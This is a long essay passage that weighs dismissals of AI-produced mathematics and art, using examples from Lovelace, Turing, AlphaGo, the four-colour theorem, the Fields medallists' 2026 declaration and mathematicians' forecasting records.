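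Opinions differ about the originality of the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues cite a comment on X that the proof contains "nothing much" new, and note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the paper also proves a new *sieve*, a tool for picking out numbers such as primes. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that "no one ever imagined" a result this strong would come without the full Riemann hypothesis. These views can all be right, because familiar parts may have been combined in an unexpected way.

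Other praise was for the size of an advance, which is a reason to admire the result but doesn't show whether the method was new. Steven Strogatz, quoted by thezvi, compared the improvement in matrix multiplication with Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looked for new ideas more systematically, in 38 of the 372 families of results. It graded one of the central devices in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as "new" and the proof about the zeta function as a combination "leaning new". The proofs often applied an established method in a new setting. For example, a 1983 theorem about certain maps helped to settle a question about an infinite group. Some devices were uncredited rediscoveries. None of the 38 contained a new foundational theory on the scale of *motives* or *perfectoid spaces*, which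 changed how mathematicians approach whole areas of geometry and number theory.

These verdicts are provisional because AI systems made the initial readings and suggested the grades, and they did not always do a new literature search. A better test is whether mathematicians can use the devices elsewhere. Xie reports one early case, in which a lemma from a proof about three-layer circuits also gives a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

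Unimpressed reactions were often about the quality of the writing or the correctness of the proofs rather than originality. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University complained that the release was disorganised and sloppy and that some proofs were wrong. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) was still reporting complaints about almost impenetrable papers. An editor could fairly reject a paper for being unreadable, but its proof may still contain a new idea. An early verdict of "nothing new" is also less reliable when a proof is unreadable, because few people can have followed the argument.

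Woit also asked whether the model took its proofs from mathematicians' private work. That would be a serious objection to the proofs' originality, but as with the Navier–Stokes result, it needs evidence of what the model had access to. His complaint that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding is a value claim.

Marcus's point about theories has held up best. Nobody has identified a major new theory in the October papers, though most mathematicians never create one either. OpenAI's prompts asked the model to solve stated problems, so the papers are weak evidence about what it would produce if asked for a theory. To find out, researchers could give a model a field whose known results don't yet fit together, ask it for definitions that would connect them, and see whether specialists adopt any of them.

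## Judging the appeal to a special human quality

Someone may accept that a program did more than search or recall and still say that it lacks a quality only people have, such as originality or understanding. To judge this claim, you need to know whether the quality is supposed to show in the finished work, in the process that produced it, or only in the experience of whoever made it.

Readers of a poem about grief can judge from the page whether its images are fresh. To find out whether the poet borrowed them, they need to know what the poet had read. Neither the page nor the reading list can settle whether the poet felt any grief. If a critic means that a machine lacks such feeling, nothing the machine writes could count for or against the claim. The words critics usually use can have more than one of these meanings, so the table gives the meaning of each word that is easiest to test.

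| Quality | Where it shows | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | The work, and partly the process | Earlier literature, and what the system had seen |
| Creativity | The work | Blind judgements by experts, and whether other people adopt the idea |
| Intuition | The process | Judgements made without working everything out, compared with how things turn out |
| Taste | Choices across many works | The questions a system picks, and whether specialists take them up |
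| Understanding | The work, except for what understanding feels like | Answers to new questions about the same material |

Originality is the easiest of these to find and the least impressive on its own, since a long string of random digits is almost certainly new. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden therefore defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from those that are new in history. A student or model that reinvents a known proof without having seen it has been creative in the first sense.

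Taste takes longer to test. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes it as the intuition mathematicians use to judge which techniques might work and which will lead to further conjectures. Researchers could test a model's taste by mixing its conjectures with people's, removing the names, and seeing which ones specialists decide to work on.

### Lovelace's engine and Jefferson's sonnet

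In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In another note she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use. So she expected the machine to produce new works. Her objection was to the process, because she thought anything new would come from the person who wrote the instructions.

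Alan Turing answered two versions of this appeal in 1950. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act of his own mind, but pointed out that the same would be true when a person or a book surprised him.

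The reply about surprise is the weaker of the two, since dice can also surprise people. The reply about teaching has gained force because developers now train their systems instead of specifying each step. OpenAI's staff did not know the construction that disproved the unit distance conjecture, so they could have ordered the model to produce it only in the sense that a supervisor orders a student to solve a problem. Stretching Lovelace's "order" to cover training would also give teachers the credit for everything their students later discover.

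Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, set a different standard in a June 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine also had to know that it had written the work. Jefferson required a work, a particular cause and an experience, so no sonnet, however good, could have satisfied him on its own.

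Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, but we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He then proposed an oral examination in which an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The writer answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing guessed that Jefferson would not dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like these.

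The examination replaces a question about feeling with one about understanding, which the examiner can test by asking for reasons and for the effect of a change. Current models answer such questions well. An examiner should ask about a poem the model has just written, because its training data will include a great deal about Shakespeare's poems. Good answers don't show that a model feels anything, and Turing did not think they would. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but didn't believe people had to solve that mystery before deciding whether machines could think.

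### Why Go seemed to need intuition

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, so search alone could not be enough. Chess also has too many games to search, but Deep Blue's builders could write down features that make a chess position good. Nobody managed to do this well for Go, and strong players often explained a move by saying that it felt right. People called what programmers could not write down "intuition". Krašovec notes that people went on to treat a computer's victory over the best players as impossible in principle, when the evidence showed only that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to win.

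*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind filled the gap. One neural network learned to propose moves, first from about 30 million positions in games between people and then by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. A search then explored the most promising moves. The researchers also tested the first network with the search turned off, so it chose each move without looking ahead. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulated games before every move.

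That experiment is the best evidence on the question because it separates judgement from calculation. If intuition means recognising a good move without working out the consequences, the network had it. A person's intuition may also involve a conscious feeling, but nobody had argued before 2016 that this feeling won games.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul that March. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players normally made this kind of move on the third or fourth line, since on the fifth it seemed to give away too much territory. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, called it beautiful. According to *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016, in Wired), AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000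 chance that a human would play the move.

The low probability that a human would play the move shows that it did not come from imitating people, but it doesn't show that the move was creative, since most terrible moves are just as unlikely. AlphaGo won the game, but one win is also weak evidence about a single move. The change in how people play is better evidence. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that after AlphaGo, they made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before.

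In the fourth game, Lee also played an original move, a wedge in the middle of the board at move 78. AlphaGo had given this move, too, a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. The program played badly afterwards and lost. Anyone who calls Lee's move creative because it was unexpected and strong should apply the same test to AlphaGo's.

Critics who later played down AlphaGo made several different points. Kate Crawford's point about statistics explains how the program found surprising moves, but explaining where an idea came from doesn't make it less new. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri wrote that Go has fixed rules and a closed environment, and that life is more complicated. Krašovec treats this as another way of belittling the victory, but it would be fairer to read it as a sensible limit on what the victory showed, since AlphaGo could only play Go. Meredith Broussard's objection concerns conscious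 experience, so no result in a game could have resolved it.

Terence Tao used intuition in the testable sense when he discussed mathematics in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he said that AI lacked a mathematical "sense of smell", the instinct that warns a person when an argument has gone wrong. He credited AlphaZero with a sense of smell for chess and Go positions, so he was not reserving the quality for people. To have it in mathematics, he said, AI would need to judge whether a proposed way of splitting up a problem looked likely to work.

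The objection that AI models have no sense of which approaches are viable is the best kind of claim about their abilities at a given time. The proofs of 2026 count against it as a description of current models, because a model without that sense would seldom finish a hundred-page proof. But they don't measure the ability, since a developer can run many attempts and publish the one that worked. To measure it, you could show models and mathematicians the first few steps of many proof attempts, some of which later succeeded, and ask which ones to continue.

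### What happens when people know a machine made it

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants in all, on how people react to machines that seem to have human qualities. They first sorted human attributes into those that people thought AI shared, such as logic and language, and those that people thought were distinctively human, such as having beliefs or a personality. Participants who then read an article about advances in AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human than did those who read one about trees. In the last study, a mere mention of AI's progress was enough to produce this effect.

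Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, but it is only half of the habit that Pamela McCorduck described. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they explain that participants put more weight on what machines seemed unable to do but did not rate shared attributes, such as logic and language, as any less essential. The participants were also answering a question about what makes us human, so they could rate humour as essential and still accept everything AI has done. The researchers collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, so people who use such systems every day may respond differently.

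*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, that changed only the label on an artwork. People liked the same work less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

A consistent effect can still be small. The four experiments had 427 participants on average. With that many people split into two groups, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to be statistically significant. At that size, a random person who saw the human label would like the picture more than a random person who saw the AI label only about 56% of the time. So you can't tell from the sample sizes alone whether the AI label made people like the picture much less or only slightly less.

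*AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five experiments that Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon ran with more than 1,500 people. At two art museums, they showed visitors AI-made paintings of suffering people, such as miners and survivors of disasters, but told half the visitors that the paintings were by an artist called Jamie Kendricks. Those visitors felt more empathy for the people shown. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with paintings by real artists. In an office lobby, people who thought AI had made a picture of disaster survivors were also less likely to donate part of their payment to charity. These findings concern serious subjects, and the effect may not extend to cheerful ones.

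Alwin de Rooij combined nearly 200 effect sizes from studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Knowing that an image was AI-generated made people respond less favourably and even affected how they perceived its colour and brightness. The effect on perception is hard to explain as a considered opinion about art. But one experiment can supply many effect sizes by asking about qualities such as liking, beauty and colour, so 200 effect sizes represent far fewer than 200 independent tests.

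These experiments change only the label on a work, so they don't measure how good the work is. Suppose readers give a strong poem 6 out of 7 under a human's name and 5.5 under an AI's, and give a weak poem 3 and 2.5. The bias is half a point for both. Defenders of AI art therefore can't use the bias to show that the art is good, and critics can't use the lower ratings to show that it is bad. To compare quality, researchers have to show people different works under the same label, or under none.

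Brian Porter and Edouard Machery did this for poems in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024). They showed 1,634 people ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style, and asked which were which. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. One group was told that a person had written the poems, another that AI had, and a third was told nothing about who wrote them. Participants gave lower ratings when they thought a poem was by AI, but on average they rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones.

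Readers can be biased against AI poems and still prefer them. But most of the participants seldom read poetry, and the AI poems were easier to follow than those by poets such as T. S. Eliot. The researchers suggest that some readers mistook difficult human poems for incoherent machine writing. The result shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could write poems that casual readers enjoy, a much smaller achievement than writing like Eliot.

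Specialist readers are a harder test for AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had expert and ordinary readers compare unlabelled passages in the styles of well-known authors. The experts strongly preferred the human passages to those a model wrote from a prompt, but they preferred the AI's passages after the researchers gave ChatGPT further training on an author's complete works. A critic who says that AI writing lacks a quality that good readers can see therefore has to say which model they mean and how it was trained.

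Some of the reaction to labels may be reasonable. A poem about losing a child is partly testimony, so readers can value it less when they learn that nobody lost a child. But they would be wrong to say that this makes its imagery worse.

### The proof of the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about understanding and computers for fifty years. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map drawn on a plane so that neighbouring countries have different colours. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the question to 1852. Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976 that depended on a computer.

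Appel and Haken started by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of small arrangements of countries and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. Then they showed that each arrangement is *reducible*, which means that if a map contains it, you can shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and use that to colour the original with four. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain any arrangement on the list, which contradicts the first result, so no such map exists.

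The computer checked that the arrangements were reducible, which took about 1,200 hours. Accounts of their number range from 1,482 to 1,936, partly because Appel and Haken trimmed the list. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) points out that brute force could not have proved the theorem, since there are infinitely many maps. People had the idea that reduced the problem to a finite list, and the machine carried out steps they had specified, which fits Lovelace's description.

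Some of the unease was about mistakes. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, thinks people were right to worry about errors in the code. But people also checked about ten thousand cases by hand, with Appel's 13-year-old daughter doing much of that work, and nobody seemed bothered about errors there. If the critics were concerned about reliability, they were checking the wrong part of the proof, or at least only one part. Human proofs of this theorem had a poor record. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* recounts that mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof for about ten years before someone found that it was wrong.

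Others accepted the proof but disliked it. Paul Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a proof that needed no computer but was willing to accept this one, since "beggars cannot be choosers." *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes him and two other mathematicians, who asked whether there is a short proof that a competent person could check by hand in two weeks. It also quotes Ian Stewart, who warned that it may be naive to expect every provable theorem to have an intellectually satisfying proof. If Stewart is right, some of the proofs people complain about are ugly because the theorem has no better one.

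### Thurston's account of progress

In 1994, the Fields medallist William Thurston offered the best-known explanation of the controversy. He thought it reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", beyond knowing that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier verified the entire four-colour proof using a proof assistant similar to Lean. If people had been unhappy only because they feared mistakes, this should have ended the objections. But *Explanation* (2023) still gives the proof as its first example of one that doesn't explain anything, because checking the arrangements one by one shows that all of them are reducible without showing why. Thurston seems to have been right about the complaint that lasted, though he probably underestimated how many people in 1976 were worried about the code.

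Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* is mostly about what understanding involves. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative, including as a rate of change, as the slope of a tangent, and as what you see when you look at a curve under more and more powerful microscopes. The formal definition is only one of the seven, and he says the differences between the others start to disappear when someone translates them into formal language. He also says that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in a few minutes, with gestures and drawings, while the same proof takes an hour to present in a lecture and hours or days to read in a paper.

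William Thurston concluded that mathematicians succeed if they enable people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", rather than by meeting a production quota of theorems. By this measure, an unreadable proof achieves little until somebody works out what it means. But a program that gave its users a new way to think about prime numbers would succeed, whether or not it understood anything itself.

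People who cite Thurston to show what mathematics is for are citing one influential answer, and he did not speak for the whole profession. *As Thurston Says*, a study of how later writers have used the essay, compares it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose work with computers gives a very different picture of mathematical practice.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

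On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration. Tao, who signed it, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories concede in the first sentence that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics." They object that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems a proxy for the primary goal, "conceptual understanding and insight", and warn that mass-producing answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

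The declaration's signatories are worried because AI can do mathematics, so people who cite it as proof that AI can't really do mathematics have misread it. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, so long-standing hostility to the technology can't explain his signature.

The declaration's central point is a value claim, but it also includes predictions that evidence could support or undermine. One is that unless willing mathematicians develop them, ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive". If that means people won't understand an idea unless they study it, it is true by definition. If it means only mathematicians will build on such ideas, it could prove false, because AI systems may develop each other's ideas. Axiom Math has already extended Alpöge and Claude's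 method.

Another plausible prediction is that students will learn less if machines solve the problems they would have practised on. Timothy Gowers, who did not sign, supports it with a story from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered that taking the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences between those, and so on, eventually gives the same number every time. When his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better. But a published solution doesn't prevent anyone from attempting a problem. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes, where Gowers began, more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers benefited because he didn't know.

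In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that he didn't sign because he disagrees about the goal. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Those at one end want above all to solve problems, and see understanding as the means. Those at the other end solve problems in order to understand. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. He and the signatories therefore disagree about values, though they have much the same opinion of what the models can do.

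Two other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't digested. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If building on such work is respectable, he sees no reason to refuse machine-generated proofs that a computer has checked. The comparison is fair on the question of trust, but the experts who wrote the classification proof could each explain their part of it, which nobody can yet do for most of the October papers.

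Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding and asked why its institutions had never acted that way. Departments count papers, and young mathematicians hear "publish or perish" before their careers begin. He wrote that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at it. This charge of inconsistency doesn't refute the declaration, because the signatories may be right about what matters even if their profession has rewarded something else. It does apply to anyone who took a famous theorem as evidence of great insight when a person proved it but now calls the same theorem a mere answer.

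### Strip-mining, Everest and practical use

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao acknowledged the progress but said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it. He said it was "like strip-mining the landscape," taking all the fruit and leaving the land barren, according to The New Indian Express.

He had been developing this argument since at least March, when he compared AI in mathematics to the arrival of cars in cities built for walking, as The Decoder reports in *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. People who prove something slowly also become experts, find new questions and record which approaches fail, while a machine that goes straight to the result produces none of this. In October he told an audience at Caltech that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was harming mathematics, according to The Indian Express.

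The strip-mining remark combines a report with a forecast. The report that people had learned "almost nothing" was probably accurate within days of the 17-million-line release, but it was already becoming out of date by early December, when Defector noted that Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof. The forecast that the land will be barren is much less certain. After the unit distance result, people used the model's idea to disprove another famous conjecture within days, and Go players improved by studying moves that came with no explanation.

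Tao's earlier belief that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new mathematics is also a reason to expect more. If he was right, those files contain new mathematics that people have yet to extract. If the proof contains nothing new, mathematicians will have learned that the problem was less special than they believed.

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all." James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in the subject once people understood it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes both. They disagree less than they seem to, because Radziwiłł is describing the proof as released and Maynard is describing what it may become after a few years of work.

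Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to a helicopter flight up Everest. Hugo Duminil-Copin made a similar comparison in September, saying that airdropping someone on the summit is very different from climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. If mathematics is only an activity that people pursue for what the effort does to them, both comparisons are apt, and no proof by a machine could count as a contribution. But if mathematics is also a body of knowledge, the comparisons fail, because other results depend on whether the hypothesis is true, regardless of how it was proved.

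The Week, which reports Cheng's remark from The Observer, also gives her view that the AI-generated proof isn't maths. This is easily confused with the claim that AI can't do maths, but the two need different evidence. Cheng is proposing a definition of maths that a machine wouldn't meet however many theorems it proved. The second claim is about whether AI can prove theorems, and it has proved this one. To find out which claim someone is making, you can ask whether a human who wrote the same 17 million lines would have been doing mathematics.

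People can value human mathematics while disputing little about AI's abilities. Richard Borcherds, a British Fields medallist, says AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, Mint reports in *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*. He expects people to carry on with mathematics anyway, as they carried on with chess. Lee Sedol came to a different conclusion about Go. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was still an entity he could not defeat. Both men accept what the machines can do, so another match or theorem would not settle which of them has the better attitude.

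Some people also dismissed OpenAI's October results as having no practical use. Scott Aaronson agreed that he knew of no direct applications. The new method for the Fourier transform is faster than the old one by such a tiny factor that he didn't expect anyone to use it soon. But he thought that people who harp on this don't understand how mathematical progress eventually leads to advances in science and technology. He had no doubt that if the relevant specialists understood the ideas in all 372 families of results, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical.

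Aaronson's answer makes usefulness depend on understanding, so it supports part of what the medallists said. It doesn't support the view that companies should leave open problems alone, which he rejected because anyone is free to try a mathematical problem and because he saw no argument that restraint would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also noticed a gap in his own case for human understanding, since people might leave it to AI to understand and apply the ideas too.

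Whether they could is a question of capability, and there is some early evidence. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's proof so badly written that she called it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one of the main constructions achieved, it put the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. This is one reader's experience with one paper, but a colleague who understood the proof would give the same sort of help.

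A proper test would borrow from Turing's oral examination. Researchers could ask a model where a proof uses each of its assumptions, what goes wrong without them, and how to adapt the argument to a related problem with no published answer. They could also give one group of graduate students the model's explanation of the proof and another group a specialist's, then ask both groups the same questions. If the model and the students who read its explanation did well, a critic could still say that the model has no experience of understanding, but could no longer use that to predict that it will fail to explain or build on a proof.

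## Testing a dismissal against a series of results

Many dismissals imply that AI will fail at something, so later results can count for or against them. Testing them this way requires a written record of what the critic said at the time, because people tend to remember the most foolish remarks, and to remember them as bolder than they were.

### Keeping a record

Each entry needs the date of the remark, its exact words, the limit it implies, and the date a system passed that limit, if one has. It also helps to note whether the speaker was describing the present or predicting the future.

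Exact words matter because a paraphrase can change the claim. In October 2026, 35 days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Terence Tao mentioned 2050 as a possible date for a proof. Zvi reprints a list of failed predictions in which Tao says the problem needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Tao thought humans and AI together might solve it by then. The list's version sounds like a limit on machines, while the article's sounds like a guess about the kind of partnership that did prove the hypothesis, 24 years sooner. You would need to see what the ellipsis leaves out before recording either version.

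Readers can easily mistake a cautious statement about the present for a forecast. In July 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." The proof came 16 months later, but Litt was describing what people could see that July. In the full passage, quoted in Willison (2025), he also calls AI's latest result "obviously immensely impressive" and says that the obstacles to good research might be solved soon, or might already have been. Similarly, Scott Aaronson complains in *On being wrong about AI* that people ridiculed him for a 2009 podcast, although he had said only that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI and was radically uncertain how long it would take.

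This defence doesn't cover someone who says "AI can't do this yet" to persuade a student that a career is safe for 30 years. That person is making a forecast, even though the sentence is in the present tense. The simplest remedy is to ask when they expect AI to be able to do it and write down the answer.

The choice of quotations can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, from April 2026, quotes Tao as saying that current AIs were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". Igor Pak of UCLA doubted that AI could make any progress on questions such as whether π + e can be written as a fraction. Someone collecting only embarrassing remarks would quote these two and leave out Ernest Ryu, a mathematician on leave from UCLA to work at OpenAI. Ryu predicted in the same article that another year would bring "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries" with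 AI's help, and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture came the month after the article. A fair record would include all three remarks, or would cover people selected before anyone looked at what they had said.

### Older forecasts that failed in both directions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told an audience of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true. The theorem forecast is harder to judge, because Simon didn't say what would count as important. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra, but few people outside the field had heard of the conjecture.

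The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this sort of optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), pointing out that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus replied, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965. Simon's ten-year deadline also passed in 1967, with no program anywhere near the championship. But Dreyfus had also argued that strong players rely on a kind of awareness that digital computers could not reproduce, and that claim needs to be assessed separately. Deep Blue became the best player without reproducing that awareness, so Dreyfus may have been right about how strong human players think but wrong about what that meant for computer chess.

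After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat people at Go, but it took less than 19 years.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, erred in the other direction. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading scans. His advice about the occupation could be bad even if his forecast about that task were nearly right, because radiologists also consult with doctors, perform procedures and decide what to do about an unclear scan.

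### From failed proofs to gold medals

The recent record for mathematics can start in March 2025, when researchers gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. The April version of *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that the best model scored less than 25% on average. The researchers blamed flawed logic, unjustified assumptions and a lack of creativity. Their finding was about "current LLMs", and it still holds for those models.

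The 2025 study was a poor guide to the following year. MathArena, the group behind it, tested new models on the 2026 exam, and Enterprise DNA (2026) reports scores of 95.24% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the questions were different and the answers were marked by human experts in 2025 but by a jury of three AI models in 2026. The marking would have to be very lenient to explain a rise of 70 points, though, and the same jury gave Claude only 47%.

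In between, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, responded the next month in Scientific American with *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She made several points, each of which needs its own entry.

Riehl thought the comparison with students unfair because the models often produced many solutions and submitted the one they rated highest. That can help a lot. If four students work separately on a problem and each has a 30% chance of solving it, there is a 76% chance that at least one will, and the group could submit that answer if they could recognise it. This is a sound objection to saying that a model beat the contestants, but a weaker one to saying that the system can solve the problems, since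 picking out the right answer is part of solving them.

Her second point was that olympiad questions are unlike research, where a problem may take nine years instead of nine hours. That was a good reason in August 2025 not to infer research ability from a medal, but it didn't imply any limit on what models would do later. Her third point was that every model she asked had made the same subtle mistake about infinite-dimensional categories, her own subject. This is an unusually good entry because anyone with the expertise can test a new model with her question.

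Finally, she wanted AI to solve her own mathematical problems only if a computer could verify the answers, and wrote that "we aren't quite there, yet." In January 2026 people used AI to produce a proof for Erdős problem 728 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and by August models were producing Lean proofs for much harder questions.

Some people declared Riehl refuted too soon. On December 1, 2025, 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* announced that AI had overturned her view within days of its publication. Harmonic's Aristotle system had just proved Erdős problem 124 and checked the proof in Lean. But Thomas Bloom thought the solution was relatively easy and short, and possibly in the training data, and even an admirer quoted in the article described the problem as a weaker version of the original. Solving an easy problem in number theory is also little evidence about category theory.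 The article had counted the days from a reprint in the magazine's Chinese edition, when Riehl's essay was already nearly four months old, so an entry should give the date a dismissal was written.

The 2025 olympiad also shows that a record can depend on which models are tested. Riehl notes that when MathArena gave the same exam to models already on sale, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, none produced a completely correct solution. So in July 2025 "AI can't solve olympiad problems" was true of the products a critic could try, even though systems in the laboratories could solve them.

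### How Daniel Litt revised his forecast

A record that follows one person can show whether that person changed standards. Litt is a good subject because he states odds.

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by March 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal. He gave odds of three to one, risking three times what he could win, which makes sense only if you think the chance of losing is below 25%. Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms. The papers must be in number theory, the AI gets no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge.

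By January 2026 he thought 25% was "a little bit low". In an interview with Epoch AI, he said the hardest problems AI could solve were about as difficult as an easy or medium-difficulty olympiad question. He said models had perhaps never given him an idea for a deep open problem that passed "the sniff test". He gave a 15% chance that one of the known lines of attack on the Riemann hypothesis would succeed within ten years, and predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems autonomously in that time.

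A month later, Litt wrote of his bet with Besiroglu, "I now expect to lose this bet." Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his explanation that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone future ones. He thought the error showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content. Records of quotations can mislead in this way, since readers may have taken more discouragement from his tone than his numbers justified.

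The prediction of zero lasted less than eight months. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) reports that a group of AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced on September 8. OpenAI denies that the agents used other people's unpublished ideas, but if they did, Litt could reply that they weren't autonomous. The Riemann proof doesn't count against this prediction, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude. It also doesn't show that 15% was unreasonable, since things with a 15% chance do happen, though anyone who said 50% deserves more credit. Litt also lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Zvi points out how strange those odds were, and taking the bet shows only that Litt thought the chance of a proof was below a half.

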